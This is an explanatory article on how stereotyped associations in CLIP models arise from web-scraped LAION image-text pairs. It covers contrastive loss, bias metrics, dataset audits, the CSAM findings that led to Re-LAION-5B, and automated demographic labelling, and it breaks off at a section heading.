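# Tracing stereotyped and harmful associations in CLIP to the web-scraped image-text pairs it was trained on

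## How CLIP learns associations from web-scraped captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a machine-learning model that measures how well an image and a text match. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on about 400 million images and the texts found with them on the web. Other groups have since trained models of the same design on public data, many of them with the open-source program OpenCLIP, and these are also called CLIP models. People use them to search and sort images, filter datasets, and build larger systems such as image generators. Nobody writes labels for the training images, so what a CLIP model links to the word "nurse" or "criminal" depends largely on which images appeared with such words on the web.

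Some of the associations CLIP learns are harmful. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP reports significant disparities by race and gender in a test where OpenAI's developers had the model sort face photographs into categories that included crime-related labels and non-human animals. Such disparities reflect associations, which are systematic differences in the model's similarity scores between a concept's text and images of different groups of people. Tracing an association means looking for the training examples that produced it. Researchers measure the association, audit the dataset by inspecting its contents, estimate how much individual examples contributed, and check those estimates. They then retrain the model without the suspect examples to see whether the association weakens. Their success depends on how CLIP training works and on who holds the data.

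### Two encoders and a matching task

CLIP learns from image-text pairs, each consisting of an image and the text that came with it. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns the caption into an embedding of the same length. In most versions, the image encoder is a Vision Transformer, a neural network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. Because the embeddings have the same length, they can be treated as arrows in one shared space. Any text can then be compared with any image by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1.

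A user can label a photograph with this comparison alone. The user writes candidate texts, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", embeds them, and picks the one most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. The candidate texts can also include "a photo of a criminal", so if the embeddings associate certain faces with crime, the procedure can label those people as criminals.

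Training consists of a matching task. The program draws a batch of $N$ pairs, embeds all $N$ captions and all $N$ images, and computes the similarity of every caption to every image. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of caption $i$, $v_j$ for the embedding of image $j$, and

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\cos(u_i, v_j)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that the program adjusts during training. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is then

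$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ji}}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$ out of the $N$ images in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$. The loss is usually called symmetric because it treats the two directions alike.

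### A batch of three pairs

Take a batch with three pairs and the following cosine similarities. The values are invented.

| | Photo 1: woman on a hospital ward | Photo 2: man on a hospital ward | Photo 3: bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption 1: "Nurse on the night shift" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Caption 2: "Doctor on the morning round" | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Caption 3: "Red bicycle for sale" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

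With $\tau = 0.1$, the first row becomes 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5. The exponentials are 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6, and their shares of the total are 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049. The model therefore matches the nurse caption to its own photo with probability 0.592, which adds −log 0.592, or 0.52, to the loss. The doctor and bicycle captions add 0.65 and 0.10. The same calculation down the columns, which matches each photo to its caption, adds 0.55, 0.60 and 0.12. These six terms sum to a batch loss of 2.54.

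Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived how a training step changes these similarities. They studied an image-only version, but each direction of CLIP's loss has the same form. The step raises the similarity of the matching pair with a force proportional to one minus its probability, here 0.408. It lowers the similarity of each wrong match with a force proportional to that match's own probability, here 0.359 and 0.049. The upward force equals the sum of the downward forces. Most of the downward force therefore falls on wrong matches that are nearly right. For the nurse caption, 88% of it falls on the photo of the man on the ward and the remaining 12% on the bicycle. At half the temperature, the man's photo would receive 98%.

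That is enough to produce a stereotype from ordinary captions. The two hospital photos share the ward, the uniforms and the lighting, so these don't help to tell the nurse's photo from the doctor's, but the person's gender does. If captions with "nurse" mostly accompany women and captions with "doctor" mostly accompany men over many batches, the loss falls when the encoders move "nurse" towards the visual features that mark a person as a woman. No caption in the batch is offensive or even wrong, and the loss has no term for why an image and a text belong together.

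Each pair therefore pulls its own caption and photo together and also serves as a wrong answer for every other pair in the batch. Removing the doctor pair raises the probability of matching the nurse caption to its photo from 0.592 to 0.924 and lowers that caption's part of the loss from 0.52 to 0.08, even though the nurse pair is unchanged. It also removes most of the pressure that was separating "nurse" from the photo of a man.

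In a batch of three, a pair is the right answer in two terms of the loss and a wrong answer in four. Real batches are far larger. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained OpenCLIP models in batches of 86,000 to 88,000 pairs, so each pair was the right answer in two terms and a wrong one in more than 170,000. This makes it harder to work out what a single pair contributed. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, a 2024 paper on this problem, derives the two roles separately, because a pair's matching terms are separate in the formula, while its role as a wrong answer is mixed with the embeddings of all the other pairs. In practice, deleting a pair from the dataset also means that another pair takes its place in the batch and supplies wrong answers of its own.

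### How LAION built its datasets

OpenAI never published its 400 million pairs. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes the first public substitute made by LAION, a non-profit organisation. The researchers collected every image tag with alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt text is the description a web page provides in case an image cannot be displayed. They downloaded the images and removed texts of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 KB, and duplicates. They then used OpenAI's own CLIP to compute the cosine similarity of each remaining image and its text, and dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. This left about 413 million pairs.

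LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, is more than ten times as large. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with some 50 billion candidate pairs and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others. If OpenAI's model had given the doctor pair above its similarity of 0.28, the pair would have been left out of LAION-400M but just included in LAION-5B. The filter removed around 90% of the candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English texts and form LAION-2B-en, the usual training set for the larger OpenCLIP models.

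Two features of this recipe matter for tracing, and the first is the text. Alt text exists so that screen readers can describe images to blind and low-vision people, but much of it does that badly or not at all. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) collects evidence that even reputable, busy websites supply alt text for only about half of their images, and that some sites fill the field with words meant to raise their search ranking. A caption in LAION is therefore whatever the page's owner found useful to write, which on a pornographic site may be a string of ethnic and sexual keywords.

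OpenAI's CLIP also filtered LAION's data. A pair got into LAION only if that model scored its image and text as similar, so the model's associations helped determine which pairs later models learned from. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that by curating LAION-5B with CLIP, they also take on "its flaws and model biases". *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of such filters, distinguishes the raw dataset from the filtered one. LAION published the filtered one, so an audit of LAION cannot examine the pairs the filter rejected. Part of the explanation for an OpenCLIP model's bias may therefore lie in the unpublished data that OpenAI used to train CLIP.

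Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter illegal content out of their dataset, but they left most of the offensive material in. They tagged potentially offensive image-text pairs instead of deleting them, partly so that other researchers could study them.

### Open and closed training data

Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's CLIP and measure its associations, but the later steps of tracing them require the training pairs. Researchers need the pairs to audit their content, to compute each pair's influence on the trained model with an attribution method, and to retrain the model with some pairs left out. None of this is possible for the original CLIP. OpenAI states in the model card that it "will not be releasing the dataset", and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) confirms that the data remain unpublished.

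Outsiders know these data only in outline. OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which partly evened out how often different concepts appeared. LAION's recipe has no such cap. The texts also differ. Birhane and colleagues quote an online reply from one of the makers of OpenAI's dataset, who said its texts were usually an image's title and description joined together.

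The code, weights and list of training pairs are all public for OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, so researchers could study these models in place of OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues compared two models of identical architecture, one trained on LAION and the other on OpenAI's dataset. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the LAION model reached 75.2% accuracy and OpenAI's 75.5%. But when the task was to find the right image for a caption, the LAION model put it among the top five in 71.1% of cases and OpenAI's in 61.1%. They suspect that the training data caused this difference, because they had largely matched the rest of the procedure and found that batch size had little effect. If the datasets lead to such different behaviour on ordinary tasks, a bias traced to particular pairs in LAION is weak evidence about where the same bias in OpenAI's model came from.

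LAION's openness has limits too. Its datasets contain web addresses, texts and metadata but not the images themselves, which can disappear as websites change. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy downloaded in September 2022 that recovered 375.7 million pairs, or 90.7%. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recovered only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool of DataComp, another collection of links. LAION has also changed its list of links. After the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION (2024) issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. A researcher who starts today will get data close to what an older OpenCLIP model was trained on, but probably not identical to it.

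### Three claims and the evidence for each

Discussions of bias in CLIP tend to conflate three claims: that the training data contains harmful pairs, that the frequency of these pairs predicts the model's bias, and that removing them reduces that bias. The claims need different evidence, and none implies another.

Auditors can estimate how many harmful pairs a dataset contains without training a model. They define a category of harmful pair, search the dataset for it by hand or with a classifier, and ideally have people check a sample of what the classifier found. For instance, Birhane and colleagues looked up the 37,769 texts in LAION-400M that contain the word "Latina" and found that 28% had a term from a short list of mostly sexual words in the text or web address. The list included "hot" and "adult", which also occur in innocent captions, so the 28% is only a rough measure of harmful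 pairs. Even an exact share would not measure what a model learns from training on them.

Testing whether frequency predicts bias requires measuring, for many concepts, how often the concept's word occurs in captions of images that show a given group and how strongly the trained model associates the concept with that group. Girrbach and colleagues did this for gender after labelling the perceived gender of the people in LAION-400M. They report that a linear fit between the two measures predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP. This is a correlation across concepts, and the model could have learned the associations through proxies, since the words that go with men in captions may also go with certain clothes, tools and settings.

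Only an intervention can show that removing training pairs reduces the bias. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) argue that a method for attributing a model's behaviour to its data is useful insofar as it predicts what would happen if the model were trained on a given subset of that data. They warn that judging the top-ranked examples by whether they look plausible is subjective and unreliable. Influence functions use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining, but the estimate may be wrong. The direct test is to remove the chosen pairs, retrain the model, and measure the association again. This test needs a control model trained with the same number of other pairs removed, since training on less data may weaken the association just because the model learns less overall. It also needs more than one run of each kind, because two training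 runs on the same data do not produce identical models.

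## Turning a stereotype into a number that can be traced

OpenAI's paper introducing CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), attributes the model's "many social biases" to its unfiltered training pairs. That claim is too general to trace, because an attribution method needs a model output that is a single number. To get such a number from a stereotype like "nurses are women", researchers have to choose the wording, the images of people, and the formula that combines the similarities between text and images. Different choices can change the number, and may also change which training pairs it is traced to.

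### A gap between two averages

The most direct measure compares average similarities. Take a concept $c$, such as "nurse", a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men. Write $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_M$ for the word's average cosine similarity to the images in each set, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the similarities over all the images together. Girrbach and colleagues use the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

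$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M}{\sigma}.$$

A positive value means that the word lies closer to the women.

Suppose "nurse" has similarities of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26 to three images of women, and 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 to three images of men. The averages are 0.25 and 0.22, so the gap is 0.03. The mean of all six values is 0.235, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.00175. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0187, so $d$ = 0.03 / 0.0187, or about 1.60. (Dividing by six instead would give 1.76, but with thousands of images the difference is negligible.) For two groups of equal size, $d$ cannot exceed 2 because a larger gap also increases the standard deviation, so 1.60 is close to that limit.

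The division makes words comparable, because a raw gap of 0.03 is large for a word whose similarity barely varies from face to face and small for one whose similarity varies widely. But $d$ can also mislead. If a retrained model scored the women's images 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28 and the men's 0.19, 0.22 and 0.25, the average gap would still be 0.03, but $d$ would fall to 0.95, suggesting a weaker bias. A tracing study should therefore report the average gap as well as $d$.

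Since $d(c)$ compares a text with images, it also combines any associations in the two encoders, and a single value does not show which encoder an association comes from. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, tested the encoders separately. They found that the association between gender and science was large and statistically significant in the text embeddings, but small, non-significant and opposite in sign in the image embeddings.

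### Counting labels

Label rates are closer to what a user of CLIP sees. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, ran zero-shot classification on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. The candidate labels covered seven race categories for each of two genders, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). These are the shares of each group that received a label of the two harmful kinds:

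| Group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of images, and to Black people almost twice as often as to the group with the next-highest rate. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. People under 20 had the highest rates of any age group for both kinds of label, about 18% for crime-related labels and 14% for non-human ones.

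Surprisingly, White faces have the highest rate in the crime column. This may be because the race labels compete with the crime labels. If the text for "White man" matches White faces only weakly, a crime label can outscore it more easily. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, do describe CLIP as tying the label "white" to White people less closely than it ties other race labels to their groups.

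Agarwal and colleagues tested this kind of competition for age by adding the candidate label "child" and running the classification again. Among people aged 10 to 19, the share with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while among those aged 30 to 39 it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. The model was the same in both runs, and $d$ for the word "criminal" would have been identical. An extra label can only take images away from the labels already on the list, so the 29.5% rate depends partly on the model and partly on the lack of a better label. Someone who searched the training data for the cause of the full 29.5% would be trying to trace to image-text pairs an effect that came partly from the label list.

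The choice of cut-off also affects the result. Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP label photographs of members of Congress from a list of 300 occupations, and recorded every label with a probability above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering it to 0.5% added "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

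### A vocabulary for finding associations

Seven hand-picked labels can miss most of what a model has learned. Hamidieh and colleagues built the Social Bias Implications Taxonomy (So-B-IT), which has 374 words in ten categories, such as occupation, criminal justice, religion and appearance. They took words from earlier bias tests and asked GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. Each word goes into a template such as "a photo of a [noun]", and CLIP ranks FairFace images by their similarity to the resulting text.

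They report two numbers for each word. The first, called C-ASC, is $d(c)$ with one group on one side and everybody else on the other, so it works for seven races as well as for two genders. The second measures how evenly the groups share the 100 highest-ranked images. With $p_g$ as the share of group $g$ and $K$ as the number of groups, this normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{g} p_g \log p_g .$$

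$H$ is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the images show one group. If 90 of the 100 images show men, $H$ is 0.47. It is also 0.47 if 90 show women, so the group shares are needed alongside $H$ to tell which group is the majority.

In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the crime word with the highest C-ASC for Middle Eastern faces was "terrorist", at 1.05. The top behaviour word was "ambitious" for men as a whole (0.53) and "bossy" for women (0.60). More than half of the images the model returned for "homemaker" showed Indian women, who make up about a fourteenth of a collection balanced by race and gender. Scoring gender or race alone would not have revealed this. However, every list has a top word, even when there is no association. The top crime word for women was "abnormal", with a C-ASC of just 0.02, and the top political word for Black people was "populist", at −0.07, so even this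 word was slightly closer to everyone else.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared four models by average entropy. DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to show less gender bias, was the least biased by gender but the most biased by race. The LAION-2B model showed the opposite pattern. DebiasCLIP also associated "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP did. The models differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of debiasing. It is still a good reason to measure several groups when testing whether removing some pairs has helped.

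Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that So-B-IT's word list leans towards Western concerns and that FairFace's race, gender and age labels are crowd workers' guesses from photographs. So-B-IT is most useful for finding candidate associations. Once it finds a strong one, the tracing can concentrate on that word and group.

### One definition for data and model

To connect a bias in the model with a bias in the data, it helps to define both in the same way. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, do this for two kinds of bias. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example shows group $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_k$ be the share that group ought to have. The representation bias of a dataset is the largest departure from the target:

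$$\max_k \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right| .$$

If the target is half men and half women, and men appear in 80% of the images, it is 0.3. Association bias concerns labels. With $y_r$ equal to 1 if label $r$ applies to an example, it is

$$\max_{k,r} \left|\,\mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0]\,\right| .$$

If "nurse" applied to 4% of the examples with women and 1% of those without, and no other combination had a wider gap, the association bias would be 0.03. The formulas for the model's own bias are the same, except that they use the predicted probability of a group or label instead of the count.

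A dataset can have one bias without the other. It can contain equal numbers of men and women even if every nurse in it is a woman. A dataset with four times as many men as women has no association bias if the same percentage of each are nurses.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured something slightly different from these maxima. For representation bias, they took 8,000 ImageNet images and averaged the probability of "man" minus the probability of "woman". For association bias, they gave CLIP two texts at a time, an occupation and an empty string, and compared the occupation's average probability for images of men and of women. They then averaged the absolute differences over all occupations. Using an empty string as the only alternative prevents a list of rival labels from distorting the result, but the result does depend on how CLIP embeds that string. The average is a fair summary of a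 model but a poor target for tracing, because it might not change if the link between women and "nurse" weakened while the link between men and "pilot" strengthened. The signed difference for a single occupation is a better target for attribution.

### Recovering images from the model

Some harmful associations have no obvious comparison group, for instance when a model links a particular person's name to sexual content. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, studied these by inverting CLIP, which means changing an image of random noise step by step to raise its cosine similarity to a prompt. After 3,400 steps, the result was often a recognisable picture of what the prompt described. They made 100 images per prompt, each from different noise, and ran them through the safety checker of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

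The checker flagged as sexual 94 of the 100 images produced by inverting an OpenAI model with one actress's name. For each of four male actors, it flagged between 7 and 22. The actress's count was 43 with a model of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B, and 53 with one trained on LAION-400M. The order was different for another actress, whose counts were 9 with OpenAI's model, 6 with the LAION-2B model and 50 with the LAION-400M model.

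Kazemi and colleagues give no error rate for the checker on inverted images, which look unlike the photographs people normally run through it, so it is unclear how many of these flags were right. The checker also flagged images made from "A beautiful landscape" in three separate attempts. In CLIP's embedding space, the words closest to the image made from that prompt were mostly obscene, although the words closest to the prompt itself were harmless. The image may have contained sexual features, or the optimisation may have drifted into a region where CLIP's embeddings are unreliable.

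False flags distort low counts more than high ones. Suppose the checker catches every sexual image and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A count of 9 in 100 then corresponds to about 4 sexual images, and more than half of the flags are false. With a count of 94, about 92 or 93 of the images would be sexual even if the checker wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones. This assumes that the error rate is the same for every prompt, which is doubtful. If the checker wrongly flags harmless pictures of women more often, it will exaggerate the difference between actresses and actors.

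The checker also depends on CLIP. It embeds the image with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and flags the image if the embedding is too close to those of certain sexual concepts. An image tuned to score highly on one OpenAI model may therefore set off a checker built on another, which could account for part of the drop from 94 to 43 and 53. The same concern applies to a test in which Kazemi and colleagues inverted "A successful student in university" and a second CLIP model labelled 98 of the 100 images as men. People would have to look at a sample of the images to settle either point. Kazemi and colleagues caution that what appears in inverted images need not appear in ordinary uses of CLIP.

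### The same model, different probes

The same bias measure can give a score several times higher on one set of images than on another. Zhang and colleagues measured gender bias with MaxSkew, which takes the images CLIP ranks highest for a neutral description and divides each gender's share of them by its share of the whole collection. The score is the logarithm of the larger ratio, averaged over descriptions. One CLIP model scored 0.114 on UTKFace and 0.218 on FairFace, which are both collections of faces, and 0.478 on FACET, which has full-body photographs. The overrepresented gender therefore had roughly 1.12, 1.24 and 1.61 times its share of the whole collection. Full-body photographs also show clothes, tools and workplaces, so the higher score on FACET may come from these as much as from the people themselves.

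The choice of face dataset can even determine whether a remedy appears to reduce bias or increase it. Zhang and colleagues applied Biased-prompts, an existing method for debiasing text embeddings, to the same model. The score fell from 0.218 to 0.161 on FairFace but rose from 0.114 to 0.179 on UTKFace. A study that removed training pairs and tested the new model on only one face dataset could likewise reach a conclusion that doesn't hold on another.

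The choice of probes also affects how closely a model's bias appears to follow its data. Girrbach and colleagues' linear fit between captions and model bias explained 57% of the variation across concepts when they measured $d(c)$ on faces alone, 64% with photographs of whole people and 71% with images from LAION-400M. The fit was weaker when they replaced their main list of social categories with So-B-IT's words, many of them adjectives that often describe things other than people.

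*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) compared the gender bias of 29 OpenCLIP models on a collection of 4,614 photographs of people with their bias on subsets of that collection. The subsets, found by clustering, were groups of images that all the models placed together, such as sports scenes or people with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest bias on the whole collection had the highest on the guitar images. Across the 29 models, the rank correlation between overall bias and bias on a subset was 0.59 for watermarked photographs, but close to zero for sports (−0.01) and guitars (−0.12).

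This result has two limitations. Bias here means a difference in how often CLIP finds the right caption for images of men and of women, so a model could score badly without having learned any stereotype about guitarists. The subsets may also be small, since Ramos and colleagues accepted any with at least 100 images. With 50 images of each gender and a success rate of 80%, each rate would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so some of the reshuffling is probably noise. Even so, a low overall score clearly doesn't guarantee a low score on the particular kind of image a tracing study examines.

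### Checks before tracing

Influence functions work from the slope of the output, meaning how much it changes when the model's weights change very slightly. Counts have no useful slope. Suppose that for one photograph "criminal" has a similarity of 0.240 and the only other label has 0.241. The label rate counts this photograph as 0, and goes on doing so until the similarity passes 0.241, when it jumps to 1. The probability behind the label changes smoothly: with a temperature of 0.01, it goes from 0.475 to 0.525 as the similarity rises from 0.240 to 0.242. The measures differ on this point and on whether rival labels affect them:

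| Measure | Changes smoothly with the weights? | Affected by adding a candidate label? |
|---|---|---|
| $d(c)$ or C-ASC | Yes | No |
| Share of images with a given top label | No | Yes |
| Average probability of a label | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy of the top 100 images | No | No |
| Flagged images after inversion | No | No, but depends on the checker |

For most purposes, $d(c)$ is the natural choice. A researcher who cares about label rates can instead trace the average probability, then check that the label rate changes with it.

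The measure must also be stable from one training run to the next. Suppose three models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave $d$ values of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.10 for "nurse". A fall of 0.1 after removing some pairs could then be due to the seed alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained each of their setups with three seeds, which is enough to estimate this variation roughly, but repeating runs takes a lot of compute at a billion pairs per model.

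Wording takes much less work to check. "Terrorist" appears in two of So-B-IT's categories, and its C-ASC for the same model and faces was 1.05 in one and 1.11 in the other, perhaps because the templates differed. That difference is harmless, but others may not be. A researcher can compute the measure for "nurse", "a photo of a nurse" and "a person who works as a nurse", run the attribution for each, and see whether the same training pairs rank highest. For a label probability, the equivalent check is to add and remove candidate labels such as "child". It also helps to choose the pairs to remove using one collection of images and measure the retrained model on another, so that a change specific to one set of photographs is not mistaken for a weaker stereotype.

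## What audits of LAION have found

After measuring an association in a model, a researcher can audit the training data for image-text pairs that could have produced it. Auditors of the LAION datasets have searched for chosen words, checked files against lists of known illegal images, and used classifiers to label the people in the pictures. They have found harmful pairs and estimated how common some kinds are.

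### Searching for ordinary words

LAION published LAION-400M with a search page that used CLIP embeddings to find the images most similar to a typed query. Birhane and colleagues searched the version online on 12 September 2021. They got images from pornographic websites even for queries with no sexual meaning, including "big", "small", "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "Black woman", and words for relatives such as "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). Some of the images showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities. The researchers also searched for terms such as "African" and "European", "school girl" and "school boy", "CEO" and "terrorist". In their judgement, the results sexualised women and repeated Anglo-centric and Eurocentric stereotypes.

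They inspected the results by eye and blurred the examples in their paper by hand. They worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images, and they report nausea and headaches, which limits how much of a dataset people can check this way. They give no count of harmful results for each query.

Even with such counts, a results page would be weak evidence of how common such images are in the dataset. It shows only the closest matches, so a few dozen pornographic images among 413 million pairs are enough to fill it. The search also depends on CLIP, so if CLIP associates "Latina" with pornography, the search can return pornographic images whose captions don't contain the word. Birhane and colleagues raise this objection themselves, so they also searched the captions directly. Besides the texts with "Latina", they found 34,516 containing "Desi", a word for people and things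 from South Asia, and 16,766 containing "nun". About 34% of the "Desi" pairs and 16% of the "nun" pairs had a term from their list of mostly sexual words in the text or web address.

These shares may be too high. Birhane and colleagues do not specify whether a listed term had to be a whole word. If it didn't, "hot" would have matched every web address containing "photo" or "hotel". Of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs with a listed term, LAION's own automatic tag for sexual content marked 164 as unsafe, 2,291 as uncertain and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the tag is unreliable, but a reliable tag could also give these results if many of the pairs were harmless. People would have to look at a random sample of the pairs to find out which explanation is right.

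Manual inspection found harmless images paired with offensive text, which a check of the images alone would miss. Some were ordinary photographs of schoolgirls with captions full of terms that abusers search for.

Birhane and colleagues also tested whether LAION's similarity filter could favour harmful captions. They gave OpenAI's CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions of their own. The one that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so only the second would have been included in the dataset. Birhane and colleagues attribute this to gender bias in CLIP. But the second caption also mentions her smile and orange suit, which are both visible in the picture, so the test does not isolate the effect of the word "housewife".

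### Known abuse images and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

Auditors cannot look for child sexual abuse material by browsing images, as Birhane and colleagues did for pornography. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, started looking for it in LAION-5B around September 2023. He told Tech Policy Press, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outside party had noticed problematic content but failed to get anyone to act.

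Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset largely by comparing it with hashes of known abuse images. Hashes are short fingerprints computed from files. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA also matches resized or slightly altered ones. Thiel then used nearest-neighbour searches and classifiers to look for abuse images not yet on any list. He found "many hundreds" of known images, as well as new candidates that outside parties verified. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them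 where possible.

On 19 December 2023, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets down. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, and that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. For the re-release in August 2024, LAION compared hashes of LAION-5B's images and links with about 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and 3,114 more from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 links that matched, including 1,008 that the Stanford report had counted as live.

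The figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only for images already on the lists. LAION calls it an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But an abuse image that no organisation had catalogued would not match, and neither would an altered copy, because LAION used cryptographic hashes. Thiel's list covered some of this gap because his other methods had found new images, but no list can rule out other abuse images in the dataset.

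LAION removed far more than these links. The research version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million pairs that had both suspicious words and a score above 0.95 from a classifier for unsafe images. A second version, "research-safe", leaves out about 176 million, using a cut-off of 0.45 to remove most sexual images. However, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) found that some hateful text remains even after strict filtering on scores computed from images alone.

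Because of these removals, a researcher who has only the research-safe version will be missing many of the pairs most likely to be the source of a sexualised association in an older OpenCLIP model. Birhane and colleagues argued against retracting LAION-400M in 2021 for a similar reason. They said that earlier image datasets had kept circulating after their makers withdrew them, and that withdrawal would mostly stop outsiders from studying the problem. They preferred a stricter licence. The re-release moves towards this, since users must now give their affiliation and agree to research use.

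### Labelling 200 million people

A word search or a hash list finds only what the auditor already knew to look for. To get counts for a whole dataset, Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M automatically. They first used an object detector, YOLO11, which drew 276.8 million boxes around people (an appendix gives 267.4 million). A person checked 200 images and found 82.5% entirely correct. In 10%, the detector had boxed something other than a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

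For gender, they had three multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images, label 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They kept the boxes on which all three models agreed, relaxing this rule only for the rare "mixed" label. They used 100,000 of these to train and test a classifier, which then labelled all 199.9 million boxes. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the test images, but these were easy cases because they had been selected by the same agreement rule. The three models had disagreed on about 27% of the 3 million boxes. On two outside collections with human labels, the classifier was right on 95% and 90% of images.

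To label race, Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for countries and other terms connected with each of seven racial categories. They sampled a million images per category, ran the same three-way vote, and trained a classifier on 25,000 unanimous examples of each category and another 25,000 labelled "unclear". The classifier agreed with the vote on 87.4% of its test images.

Two people then labelled 648 images, as a check on both classifiers. The gender classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the human annotators chose "unclear". For race, the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

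$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. The average kappa between classifier and human was 0.638. If the raters had used all eight labels equally often, $p_e$ would be 0.125, and they would have agreed on about 68% of the images. The two humans agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.654. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is to a large extent subjective, so a better classifier would not help much. Raters disagreed often over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

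By these labels, about 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked more than half of the boxes as unclear for race, so every finding about race covers fewer than half of the people detected.

### Crime words and negative captions

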